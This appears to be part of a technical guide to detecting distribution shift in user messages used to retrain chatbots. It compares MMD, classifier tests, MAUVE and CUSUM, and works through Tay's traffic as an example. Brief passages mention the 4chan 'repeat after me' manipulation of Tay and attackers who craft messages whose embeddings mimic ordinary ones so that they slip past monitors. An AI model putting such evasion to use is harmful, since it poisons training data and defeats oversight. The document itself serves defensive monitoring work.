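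Another limit of MMD is the amount of computation it requires. Comparing 1,000 texts with 1,000 others involves about two million pairs, and comparing 100,000 with 100,000 involves about 20 billion. Gretton and colleagues offer a faster version that uses each text only once and needs little memory, but its results vary more from sample to sample. A developer can also run the full test on a random subset. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies MMD to the embeddings of safety classifiers, with a threshold from 1,000 permutations, and uses the KS test for the classifiers' scores.

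MMD can also help show where the sets differ. For any text, the developer can subtract its average similarity to the batch from its average similarity to the reference data. The texts with the lowest scores are typical of the batch but unusual for the reference data, so they are worth reading first.

### The classifier two-sample test

Instead of choosing a kernel, a developer can train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure:

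1. Label every reference text 0 and every batch text 1, with equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle the texts and divide them into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out part.
5. Compare that accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing.

If the two sets come from the same distribution, a classifier trained to tell them apart can do no better than chance on new examples. Its accuracy on n held-out texts varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), so an accuracy clearly above 50% is evidence that the distributions differ.

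Consider a batch in which a share e of the texts is of a wholly new kind, while the rest is distributed like the reference data. The best possible classifier labels every new text "batch". A text of the old kind is slightly more likely to come from the reference data, which contains more such texts, so the classifier labels it "reference". It is then right about all the reference texts and about a share e of the batch. Since the sets are equal in size, its accuracy is

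(1 + e) / 2 = 1/2 + e/2

For e = 5%, with 1,000 texts in each set, the classifier correctly labels 1,000 reference texts and 50 batch texts, or 1,050 out of 2,000 (52.5%). No classifier can do better on this problem, even though guessing would give about 50%.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derive the test's approximate power. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the accuracy has to exceed 1/2 + 1.645/(2√n). The test detects the shift half the time when this threshold equals the expected accuracy, 1/2 + e/2, which gives

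n = (1.645 / e)²

For e = 5%, an even chance of detecting the shift requires n to be about 1,080 held-out texts, in addition to those used for training. An 80% chance requires about 2,470. If the contaminated share is 10%, an even chance requires about 270 texts, and if it is 1%, about 27,000. Halving the share quadruples the number of texts required, so the accuracy test is a poor way to find a small group of unusual messages in a large batch.

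Part of the problem is that accuracy discards information by giving the same weight to confident predictions and near guesses. In the ideal case above, the classifier labels a text "batch" only if it is of the new kind. If the sets were alike, each text with that label would be equally likely to come from either set, and five such texts would all come from the batch only about 3% of the time (1 in 32). A held-out sample of 200 texts, half from each set, contains five of the new kind on average. A test that counted only these texts could therefore detect the shift slightly more than half the time with 200 held-out texts instead of 1,080. A real classifier would make mistakes, and it would first need enough examples to learn what the new kind looks like.

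*Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) bases its test on the classifier's estimated probabilities. This test approximates the likelihood ratio test, which is the most powerful test available when both distributions are known. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) objects to the accuracy test because accuracy can take only a limited number of values, which lowers the test's power, and because the texts used for training are no longer available for testing. This makes the method unsuitable for small data sets.

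A classifier's accuracy can be misleading when the two sets differ in size. With 10,000 reference texts and 1,000 batch texts, a classifier that labels everything "reference" is right 91% of the time without having learned any difference between the sets. Ordinary classifiers tend to do this because they minimise total errors, as *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) explains. The developer can draw equal numbers of texts from both sets, or average the error rates of the two sets and adjust the classifier's cut-off accordingly.

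The test works well on text when the differences are large. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used it on papers from NIPS, a machine-learning conference, to distinguish categories such as neuroscience and deep learning. With 138 to 394 test papers and a 1% significance level, a small neural network detected the difference in every one of 500 trials for all five pairs of categories. It gave a false alarm in 0.2% of trials when both sets came from the same category. The network's internal features also showed what distinguished the categories. The features for Bayesian inference included the word stems "infer", "markov" and "carlo".

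A classifier may also detect an irrelevant difference. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared real photographs with computer-generated ones, the tests reached near-perfect accuracy however good the images looked, because the generator left a faint checkerboard pattern in the pixels. They got useful results only after replacing the pixels with features from a network trained on natural photographs. A chatbot company could have the same problem if a software update changed curly quotation marks to straight ones after it collected the reference data but before it collected the batch. A developer should read some of the texts that the classifier labels most confidently before drawing conclusions from its accuracy.

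### MAUVE

MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021 to evaluate machine-written text, returns to the idea of bins but derives them from embeddings. The method embeds all the texts and groups them into clusters of similar texts. It then calculates each set's share in every cluster, r for the reference data and b for the batch, and compares both with a mixture of the two:

m = λr + (1 − λ)b, with λ between 0 and 1

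The comparison uses Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ / qⱼ), which is zero when p and q are the same and grows as they separate. KL(b‖m) is large if the batch contains kinds of text that are rare in the reference data. KL(r‖m) is large if the batch lacks kinds of text that are common there. For each value of λ, MAUVE turns the two divergences into a point:

( exp[−c · KL(b‖m)], exp[−c · KL(r‖m)] )

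where c is a scaling constant. As λ varies, the points trace a curve, and the MAUVE score is the area under it. The score is 1 when the shares are identical and approaches 0 when the two sets have no clusters in common.

PSI equals KL(b‖r) + KL(r‖b), so it becomes infinite if only one set has texts in a bin. MAUVE avoids this because its mixture contains some of every kind of text found in either set. However, such a bounded measure can be less sensitive, as *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* notes in comparing PSI with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which also uses a mixture.

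The MAUVE score has no natural threshold. The score depends on the embedding, the number of clusters and the size of the samples, and even two random samples from one source score slightly below 1. A developer can find the normal range by calculating the score for many random pairs of samples from the reference data.

### How the methods compare

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is the best-known comparison of such methods. The researchers used images, mainly from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They altered the test images in ten ways, for example by adding noise, rotating them, making adversarial changes designed to mislead a classifier, or removing images of one class. Most of these shifts affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. The researchers then measured how often each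 method detected the shift at the 5% significance level, using from 10 to 10,000 images.

Most of the methods first reduced each image to a short list of numbers and then applied a statistical test. The reductions included standard statistical compression, neural networks called autoencoders, and the outputs of a classifier trained to recognise the ten classes. The test was either MMD on all the numbers together or a KS test on each number with a Bonferroni correction. Rabanser and colleagues also tried a classifier trained to tell old images from new ones.

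| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the class probabilities from the existing classifier | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on the output of an untrained autoencoder | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| KS tests on the raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Classifier trained to tell old images from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Each percentage is the share of simulated shifts that a method detected. KS tests on the existing classifier's probabilities performed best overall, even though the method's theory covers only changes in the mix of classes. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate tests with a strict correction did about as well as MMD. The new classifier did badly with 100 images or fewer, as expected of a method that trains on half its data.

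The number of images needed depended heavily on the size of the shift and the share of images it affected. The best method detected large shifts more than half the time with 20 images, medium ones with 500, and small ones only with 10,000. An even chance of detection took 50 images when half of them had changed, and 1,000 when a tenth had. The tests also found a significant difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which are supposed to be a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. This difference did not harm the classifier, so a shift can be harmless even when the p-value is very small.

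*Failing Loudly* left text to later work and is now mainly of historical interest for that use. Researchers have since made similar comparisons with text embeddings. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) proposes a test based on nearest neighbours. For each reference text, the test finds the most similar texts in the reference set and the batch combined, then counts how many are also reference texts. If the batch is different, reference texts tend to have one another as neighbours. The paper compares this test with MMD, an older nearest-neighbour test, Hotelling's test of average values, and Sinkhorn divergence, which measures the effort needed to move one cloud of points onto the other.

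On artificial data with 250 points in each set, the best test depended on the type of shift. MMD and Hotelling's test did best when the whole cloud of points moved in one direction. When the cloud spread out around the same centre, the new test did best and MMD came second, while the older nearest-neighbour test lost almost all its power. Zakharov and colleagues then compared human-written abstracts with ones written by GPT-4, and most of the tests distinguished them with moderate sample sizes. The new test did not keep to the intended 5% false-alarm rate when its threshold came from a theoretical formula, but setting the threshold with the permutation test described above corrected this. MMD is a reasonable default because it was the only method near the top for both artificial shifts, and the new test's false alarms are a good reason to set MMD's threshold by permutation too.

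In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared four measures on real messages from the WildChat collection, using 1,000 messages in each set. As a baseline, they calculated each measure for 72 random pairs of sets. MAUVE separated the shifted sets from the random ones most clearly. For example, when the two sets came from different groups of users, it averaged 0.61, compared with 0.96 for random pairs. BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, averaged 0.49 against 0.57, and a measure of how well one set's embeddings represent the other's averaged 0.47 against 0.50.

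Perplexity came closest to the random baseline. It measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Seegmiller and Preum trained models on the older messages and used them to predict the newer ones. They suspect that the models had already seen so much text before this training that even unfamiliar messages were easy to predict. A developer who relied on perplexity alone could have concluded that the messages had hardly changed. The study supports MAUVE over the three alternatives it tested, but it did not include MMD or a classifier test, and it did not compare the measures at a fixed rate of false alarms.

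### What an embedding can hide

A test can detect a difference between two sets of text only if that difference remains after the texts are converted into numbers. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that the same two-sample test can give different results with different representations. If two different texts have the same embedding, no test on the embeddings can tell them apart, however many examples it uses.

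Negation is often hard to detect. "This vaccine is safe for children" and "This vaccine is not safe for children" have the same topic and almost the same words, so many embedding models place them close together. Suppose the kernel gives them a similarity of 0.98. If every reference text were the first sentence and every batch text the second, MMD² would be 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.98, or 0.04. For a change to an unrelated topic with a similarity of 0.3, it would be 1.4, or 35 times as much. If only 5% of the batch were negated and the rest were unchanged, MMD² would be 0.0001, which would be easy to miss among the ordinary variation in a real batch. But a model trained on enough such messages might learn the opposite of what it learned from the reference data.

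A single measurement may work better here. If a classifier labels whether each message calls the vaccine safe, the change becomes a difference between two shares, which the z-test could detect with a moderate number of texts. Counting messages that contain "repeat after me" could also reveal a new command that is hard to detect from embeddings because the rest of the message varies so much. But the developer has to think of these measurements in advance, whereas MMD or a trained classifier can pick up changes that nobody anticipated. It therefore makes sense to combine a few specific measurements with a general test on embeddings.

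An attacker who knows which embedding a company uses could also write harmful messages whose embeddings resemble those of ordinary ones, and the batch would then pass a test on those embeddings. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a shift that leaves the reduced representation unchanged is easy to construct. They considered such a shift very unlikely to happen by accident, but did not offer their method as a defence against deliberate attacks.

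## Choosing the data to compare against

A two-sample test shows only that a retraining batch differs from the reference data, so the choice of reference data determines which changes a developer can detect. A batch may closely resemble last week's messages but differ greatly from the model's original training data.

### Four kinds of reference data

The most obvious choice is a sample of the original training data. Because the sample stays the same, small changes from batch to batch add up until a test detects them. For a chatbot, the sample should come from the conversations used to fine-tune the model, because almost any user message differs from the web pages and books in the rest of the training data. Harmless changes also add up. After a year of new topics and new users, a test may flag every batch, and the developer learns little about the latest one. The original data can also contain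 material the developer wants to keep out. If 2% of the original data is abusive, a batch with 2% abuse will pass.

The last accepted batch is better for finding sudden changes, such as a new command that spreads within a day, because the season, the product and most of the users are still the same. However, each accepted batch becomes the standard for the next one, so many small changes can add up to a large one without triggering an alarm.

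A moving window pools several recent batches, which reduces the effect of chance and of any single odd week. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) warns that small windows suit sudden drift but may miss gradual change, while large ones may miss rapid drift. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) also describes a growing window, which keeps everything since the start but still absorbs each new batch. Developers can use fixed and moving references side by side. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of drift in e-commerce, applies a moving reference to one data set and a fixed sample from before the drift to another, and notes that the fixed sample requires much less computation.

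The fourth option is a small curated set of perhaps a thousand messages and replies that people have read and judged fit for training. It does not depend on what users wrote in the past, so it can expose abuse that was already common in the original data. But it is too small and selective for testing whether a new batch has the same distribution. Reviewers tend to leave out half-finished messages and unfamiliar dialects, so almost every real batch will differ from it. A developer can instead look for messages in the batch that have no close neighbour in the curated set and read a sample of them. This misses changes in proportion, because each message may still have a close neighbour even if half the batch is suddenly about football.

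### Slow drift

Suppose a chatbot receives 6,000 messages a week. At first 1% of them are abusive, and this share grows by a tenth every week. After 24 weeks it is 1% × 1.1²⁴, or 9.8%.

If a developer uses the z-test to compare each week with the week before, the expected value of z is 0.54 in week 1, when the share rises from 1% to 1.1%, and 1.68 in week 24, when it rises from 9.0% to 9.8%. The expected z stays below 1.96 throughout. If the developer instead compares each week with 6,000 messages from the original data, the expected z is 1.69 in week 3, 2.30 in week 4 and 21 in week 24.

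The table shows when the expected z first exceeds 1.96, for this case and for a slower one.

| Reference data | Abusive share grows by 10% a week | Abusive share grows by 3% a week |
|---|---|---|
| The week before (6,000 messages) | Week 27, at 13% | Week 139, at 61% |
| The four weeks before (24,000 messages) | Week 5, at 1.6% | Week 88, at 13% |
| Original data (6,000 messages) | Week 4, at 1.5% | Week 12, at 1.4% |

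The four-week window detects the faster drift almost as well as the original data does, partly because it contains four times as many messages. It fails to detect the slower drift for more than a year, because the window takes in the growing abuse as it moves forward.

Chance moves each z up or down by about 1, so about four of the 24 weekly comparisons would exceed 1.96, compared with about one if nothing were changing. A developer who looked at these alarms together might notice the trend, but could easily dismiss it if they investigated each alarm separately and found a rise of about a percentage point each time.

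Two comparisons are useful, one with the last batch or a short window and one with the original data. If only the comparison with the original data raises an alarm, the change has probably built up slowly.

### When the original data is gone

A company may have to delete its original training data because users ask it to, or because a licence or retention period has ended. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's open model may never have had that model's original training data.

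If the company knows it will lose the data, it can store summaries. The z-test needs only the number of texts and the share with a given property. PSI needs the share in each bin, and the KS test needs the curve of scores, which a few hundred points describe well. For MAUVE, the company can keep the centre of each cluster and its share of the texts. For MMD, it can store the average similarity within the reference data as a single number, but comparing the batch with the reference data requires the individual embeddings, which can reveal much of the original text.

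Developers who keep only summaries of old messages have to anticipate what they will want to know later. If nobody counted messages about vaccines before the old data was deleted, nobody can find out whether such messages have become more common. The company also has to keep the old embedding model, because embeddings from a new model can't be compared with the stored ones. When an alarm sounds, developers can read the new messages but not the old ones.

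A trained model can also act as a summary of the old data. Hinder and colleagues describe detectors that train a model on the old data and raise an alarm when its error on new data rises. They do not recommend this for general monitoring, because data can change without affecting the model's error. Perplexity seems to have the same weakness. In Seegmiller and Preum's WildChat comparison, average perplexity was slightly lower for messages from different groups of users than for random pairs of sets, although a real shift should have raised it.

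If a company has neither the data nor any summaries, it can use the earliest batch it still has as a fixed reference. This will reveal slow drift after that batch, but not changes that happened before it.

### How far ordinary messages drift

The WildChat comparison was part of a larger study called LENS, which shows how much users' messages change without any attack. Seegmiller and Preum took the opening messages of 479,000 English conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 and created 192 settings in which the test messages came from a different time, place or user group than the training data. The user groups were based on how early people had joined and how much they wrote.

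They then trained three open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models. In every setting, each model answered 100 test messages, and so did a comparison model with the same base model, trained on data from the same period, place or group as the test messages. GPT-4o judged which reply was better.

| Difference between training and test messages | Settings | Average MAUVE | Lost to the rival | Beat the rival |
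|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

All three MAUVE averages are well below the 0.96 for random pairs.

Across all settings, the models lost 73% of their comparisons with models trained on data from the right period, place or group. This figure measures how often they did worse, not how much worse they did, so a model could lose most comparisons by a small margin and still give good answers.

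The average also combines very different results for shifts over time and shifts across places or user groups. Over time, the models lost only slightly more often than they won. One reason may be that their rivals had trained on all the months up to the test month, so the two training sets covered some of the same period. The results for places and user groups are so one-sided that they call for some caution, since the two models shared a base and each had trained on only 5,000 or 10,000 examples. A useful control would be to train both models on random splits of the same data, in which case each should win about equally often. Seegmiller and Preum don't report this control, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss the shift itself caused.

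MAUVE is only a rough guide to the losses. As the gap between training and test data grew from one month to several, the MAUVE score fell and the models lost more often. Messages from Tokyo and California were unusually similar, with a score of 0.54. A model trained on Tokyo's messages lost 77% of comparisons on California's, compared with 88% for places in general. But the user groups had about twice the loss rate of the time settings, even though their average score was higher. Seegmiller and Preum describe shift and loss as correlated but give no coefficient. A developer therefore cannot convert a MAUVE score into an expected loss of quality.

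Much of the drift was harmless. In a small sample that Seegmiller and Preum read, later messages tended to be longer and contain more formatting instructions, and heavy users often reused templates. One message from Paris was in French, although the study was limited to messages classified as English, so language may explain part of the difference between places.

### Finding the normal range

Because ordinary messages drift this much, the hypothesis that "nothing has changed" is almost always false, and a large batch will nearly always fail a test of it. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) gives the example of a model that classifies photographs of animals. Photographs taken at night differ from reference data that also includes daytime ones, so a test of equality raises an alarm at every step, which hides any unexpected change. The example comes from *Context-Aware Drift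 Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022), which notes that people often respond by making the detector less sensitive, and therefore worse at finding the changes that matter.

A more useful test is whether a new batch differs from the reference data more than batches usually do. Random splits of the reference data are too strict a standard on their own, because they differ only by chance. In the LENS study, the scores of random pairs had a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a limit based on them would have flagged nearly every later month. Past accepted batches also reflect ordinary changes in what users write, so the developer compares each of them with the reference data, using the same number of messages as for the new batch, and sees where the new batch's score falls among theirs. If weeks were interchangeable, a new weekly batch would differ more than all of the previous 52 only once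 in 53 weeks on average. Real weeks are not fully interchangeable, so the actual rate may differ. Harmful batches accepted by mistake will also make the normal range too wide, so the developer should remove any that later turn out to be bad.

The reference data should also match the new batch in characteristics such as language and season. Suppose a toxicity classifier flags 1% of English messages and 3% of Spanish ones, and a tenth of the reference messages are in Spanish. The classifier then flags 1.2% of the reference data. After a launch in Mexico, half the new messages are in Spanish, and the flagged share rises to 2%. With 6,000 messages in each set, z is 3.5, although nothing has changed within either language. If the developer gives the two languages equal weight in the reference data, the flagged share there is also 2% and the difference disappears. Similarly, a December batch is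 best compared with one from the previous December because, as Hinder and colleagues point out, old patterns can return with the seasons.

Cobb and Van Looveren extend this idea to MMD. Their method uses only a text's context, such as its language or the time of day, to estimate the chance that the text belongs to the new batch. The permutation test then assigns the label "batch" according to these chances, instead of giving every text the same chance. In the example, Spanish messages receive the label more often in every shuffle, so the new mix of languages alone does not cause an alarm. The method cannot judge a language that is missing from the reference data.

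The developer has to be careful about which differences to ignore. Suppose visitors from one forum have always sent the chatbot abuse. If the developer treats the forum as context, a tenfold increase in these visitors won't trigger an alarm, because they still write the way the forum's visitors always have. Language and season are usually safer to treat as context, although changes in them can also coincide with a harmful change.

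### When the model's own text returns

Some of the text in a retraining batch may come from the model itself. A developer who trains on logged replies uses the model's output directly, but users also paste replies into their messages, for example to ask for a shorter version. The developer can find copied passages by searching its own logs, but will probably miss paraphrases and text from other developers' models.

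Models may also influence what people write themselves. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that the variety of concepts in WildChat users' messages fell abruptly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower. In some cases variety increased, perhaps because people had learned to use the models for more purposes. The paper presents the falls as evidence that models reinforce users' existing beliefs, but a new version may also attract different users or encourage different tasks.

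When a model gets worse because it trains on the output of earlier models, researchers call this model collapse. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe the training data in round t as a mixture:

Dₜ = (1 − λₜ) · D₀ + λₜ · pₜ

Here D₀ is the distribution of human data, pₜ is the distribution of the model's output, and λₜ is the share of model output in the mixture. Rare material is the most likely to be lost. If a topic makes up 0.1% of the model's output, a random sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of containing none of it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A model that learned only from that sample, and reproduced only what was in it, would never mention the topic again, though fresh human text could bring it back. Xie and Hu recommend watching for fewer distinct word sequences, more predictable text, and worse results on rare names and topics.

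Researchers still disagree about how serious model collapse is. Xie and Hu write that even a small proportion of model output can cause collapse, and that most researchers consider it irreversible. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% can stop a model from improving as its training data grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that many of the alarming results assume that developers delete all earlier data after each round. They also found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, and another group disagreed because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues still consider the loss of rare data a real threat.

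Adding new data to the old, rather than replacing it, seems to help, but *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports a dispute over whether this prevents collapse or only delays it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) gives an exact condition for avoiding collapse in several kinds of statistical model, including linear regression. Every model must receive information from a stable source, such as natural data, either directly or through other models. Errors then stay under control however many rounds there are. A model with natural data of its own can still collapse if it also learns from a model that has no stable source.

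The amount of fresh data matters too. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), errors kept building up in an example where a tenth of each round's data was fresh. Researchers have tested large language models less over many rounds. The large-scale experiments in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), for instance, cover a single round.

Schaeffer and colleagues base their reassurance on how companies train new models on growing collections of web data. A company that repeatedly updates a chatbot on only its newest batch is closer to the pessimistic case, because each update omits the earlier data. Mixing original data into each batch reduces this risk, so the original data is worth keeping for training as well as for comparison. The original data is also the best reference for detecting a gradual loss of variety. A fixed sample from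 before the model's release keeps its original variety, whereas a moving reference narrows along with the batches and can hide a decline that is small from one batch to the next.

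## Setting the alarm: a worked example on Tay's traffic

A developer can look for drift as messages arrive, without waiting for a complete batch. The developer updates a statistic with each message, or each hour, and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold. Statisticians call this sequential detection. Tay's traffic can serve as an example, although most of the figures have to be assumed.

### False alarms and detection delay

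The detection delay is the number of messages, or the time, between the start of a shift and the alarm. Lowering the threshold shortens the delay but produces more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a simulated series whose average rises from 0 to 0.1 after 500 observations. The standard deviation is 1, so the change is invisible in a plot. With a threshold of 2, the detector raises an alarm 60 observations after the change. With a threshold of 1, it would detect the change much sooner but also raise a false alarm at observation 112.

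An alarm also needs separate thresholds for certainty and effect size. With enough messages, even a trivial rise in abuse pushes z above 3, while a threshold on the abusive share alone gives false alarms when samples are small. If 1% of messages are normally abusive, a minute with 100 messages contains three or more abusive ones about 8% of the time by chance, so an alarm set at 3% would go off falsely about five times an hour. A developer could require both a z above 3 and an abusive share above 2%.

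*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) builds both thresholds into one sequential test. It compares two versions of a model rather than two sets of data, but the principle is the same. The test gives both versions the same prompts, scores their replies for a property such as toxicity, and tracks the winnings from a notional bet that the scores will differ. It raises an alarm when the winnings reach 1/α times the original stake, or 20 times for α = 5%, which limits the chance of a false alarm to α. A second setting, ε, is the size of change the developer will tolerate. The test divides the winnings by exp(ε) in every round so that small differences don't make them grow.

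### The assumptions

The calculation rests on five assumptions:

1. Tay receives 6,000 messages an hour. This is the average rate at which it sent tweets (96,000 in 16 hours). The number of messages it received is unknown, so its outgoing tweets stand in for them.
2. Normally 1% of the messages are abusive.
3. The share jumps to 5% at 16:55, when instructions for "repeat after me" appeared on 4chan, and stays there.
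4. The developer can tell without error which messages are abusive.
5. Each message is independent of the others.

Two studies that drew on a record of every public tweet from a single day in September 2022 offer a rough check on the 1%. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, had people label 240,000 tweets and found that 0.7% were hateful on average, and 0.4% in English. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful, such as insults and swearing, were at least 2.5 times as common in every language. Together, the two kinds made up at least 1.4% of English tweets. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, applied Twitter's own policy on hateful conduct to 540,000 tweets and found that 0.29% were hateful on average. The 1% is therefore too high for hate speech alone and too low if it is meant to cover all offensive messages.

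Neither study measured what people send to one conspicuous account, which may attract more abuse than Twitter as a whole. Researchers from Amnesty International and the software company Element AI did collect tweets directed at 778 female journalists and politicians, and volunteers assessed 288,000 of them, according to Quartz's *A “troll patrol” scrutinized Twitter to see how bad its abuse problem is*. A company could measure a baseline for its own chatbot in a similar way during a limited trial.

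The 5% is illustrative, and the real change was probably less sudden. Posters on 4chan had been provoking Tay since late morning, so the abusive share may have risen hours before anyone discovered the command.

### Checking once an hour

In a full hour after the shift, 300 abusive messages arrive where the developer expected 60. If the normal share is known to be 1%, chance moves the hourly count by about √(6,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or 7.7 messages, so

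z = (300 − 60) / 7.7 ≈ 31

If the 1% is an estimate from 6,000 reference messages, the two-proportion test gives a z of about 13. Either result is far larger than chance would produce.

PSI gives a very different impression. With two bins, abusive and other, it is

PSI = (0.05 − 0.01) ln(0.05/0.01) + (0.95 − 0.99) ln(0.95/0.99) ≈ 0.066

Abuse has increased fivefold, but PSI is still below its usual lower threshold of 0.1, so a developer who used the banks' thresholds would have let this batch through. PSI would exceed the upper threshold of 0.25 only when about 11% of messages were abusive. The shift has an effect size of 0.40 on the measure that du Pisanie and colleagues propose, which is four times their suggested limit.

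An hourly check can be slow even with z. At 17:00 the developer checks the past hour, in which only the last five minutes were affected. That hour contains about 80 abusive messages, and z is 2.6. If the alarm requires a z above 3, it goes off at 18:00, 65 minutes after the shift began.

Checking every few minutes would shorten the wait, but each check would have fewer messages to go on. Xie and colleagues describe this weakness in the Shewhart chart, a standard method in factory quality control that judges each observation or batch by itself and ignores earlier ones. Ignoring them matters most when the change is small.

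### The cumulative sum

The statistician E. S. Page proposed a method in 1954 that keeps this information. His cumulative sum, or CUSUM, carries a running score from one message to the next. The developer first specifies what normal and shifted traffic look like, here 1% and 5% abusive messages. The procedure is then:

1. Start the score W at zero.
2. For each message, calculate how much more probable it is in shifted traffic than in normal traffic, and take the logarithm of that ratio.
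3. Add the result to W.
4. If W is now below zero, set it back to zero.
5. Raise an alarm when W reaches the threshold b.

An abusive message is five times as probable after the shift, so it adds ln(0.05/0.01), or 1.609. Any other message is slightly less probable after the shift and adds ln(0.95/0.99), which is −0.0412. One abusive message therefore outweighs 39 others.

In normal traffic, about 99 other messages arrive for each abusive one. Together they subtract 4.1 from W, more than the 1.609 that the abusive message adds, so W keeps returning to zero. After the shift, only 19 others arrive for each abusive message, and W rises by 1.609 − 19 × 0.0412, or 0.826, with every 20 messages. W reaches a threshold of 15 after about 363 messages, roughly 18 of them abusive. At 100 messages a minute, that takes less than four minutes, so the alarm would go off at about 16:59.

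The reset in step 4 keeps a period of normal messages from delaying the alarm. Without it, six hours of normal messages would lower W to about −890, and the abuse would then take more than three and a half hours to bring it back to zero.

*Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a review of the theory, gives general formulas for the trade-off between false alarms and delay. With a threshold of b, the average time to a false alarm is at least eᵇ messages, and the average delay is approximately b/D messages. D is the average amount that each message adds after the shift. It equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence between shifted and normal traffic, which is 0.0413 here.

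| Threshold b | Average delay | Guaranteed average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 121 messages (1.2 minutes) | 148 messages (1.5 minutes) |
| 10 | 242 messages (2.4 minutes) | 22,000 messages (3.7 hours) |
| 15 | 363 messages (3.6 minutes) | 3.3 million messages (22.7 days) |
| 20 | 484 messages (4.8 minutes) | 485 million messages (9 years) |

Raising the threshold from 10 to 15 adds just over a minute of delay and increases the guaranteed time between false alarms from a few hours to more than three weeks. The guarantee is conservative, since the true average in this example would be several years if all five assumptions held. Under the same conditions, no other method with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter average delay in the worst case.

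*State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) notes that in many surveillance applications, the chance of a false alarm within a given period is a better measure than an average. This is particularly relevant to a chatbot that ran for less than a day. If messages are independent, that chance is at most the number of messages divided by eᵇ, where b is the threshold. For Tay's 96,000 messages and a threshold of 15, it is below 3%.

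The two shares the developer chooses at the start also determine which changes the method can find. W tends to rise only if more than 2.5% of messages are abusive. If abuse merely doubles, from 1% to 2%, W still tends to fall, and an alarm may not come for a very long time. The choice of 5% therefore determines how large a change must be for the method to detect it, while b sets how strong the evidence must be before an alarm. A mistake about the normal share is more serious. If 3% of messages had been abusive all along, the detector would raise an alarm about every 15 minutes even though nothing had changed.

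### Adaptive windows

ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", does not require the developer to specify either share. Bifet and Gavaldà designed it so that users wouldn't have to guess how quickly their data changes (*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, 2007). The method keeps a window of recent messages and looks for a point that divides it into an older and a newer part with clearly different averages. If it finds one, it drops the older part and reports a change. Otherwise the window keeps growing. Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on its rates of false alarms and missed changes.

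By 16:55, ADWIN might have tens of thousands of messages in its window, about 1% of them abusive. As new abusive messages arrived, the difference in abuse rate between the older and newer parts of the window would become too large to be explained by chance, and ADWIN would drop the morning's messages. 5% would then become its baseline and it would raise no further alarm, so a training gate would still need a fixed reference.

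### When the classifier makes mistakes

A company has to rely on a classifier to label 6,000 messages an hour. Suppose that it catches 90% of abusive messages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Before the shift it flags

0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 5% = 5.85%

of all messages, and most of the flags are wrong. After the shift it flags 9.25%. The developer sees 555 flagged messages in an hour instead of 351, and z is still about 11. Each flag is weaker evidence, though, so the cumulative sum takes about 17 minutes to raise an alarm instead of four.

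Real classifiers can do worse than this. Tonneau and colleagues found in 2024 that even with the best public classifier for each language, moderators would have to review at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones. In the 2026 study, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. Many of the wrongly flagged tweets were merely rude or quoted someone else's hate speech. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 also caught most of the hateful tweets only by flagging a great many harmless ones. A newer model may do better, but even trained people agree only moderately on what counts as hate speech.

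The table applies roughly these error rates to Tay, with the same shift from 1% to 5%. The last two rows are approximations because the studies measured hate speech in tweets rather than abuse in messages to a chatbot.

| Classifier | Flagged before | Flagged after | z after a full hour | Cumulative sum raises an alarm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 1% | 5% | 31 | 4 minutes |
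| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% of the rest | 5.9% | 9.3% | 11 | 17 minutes |
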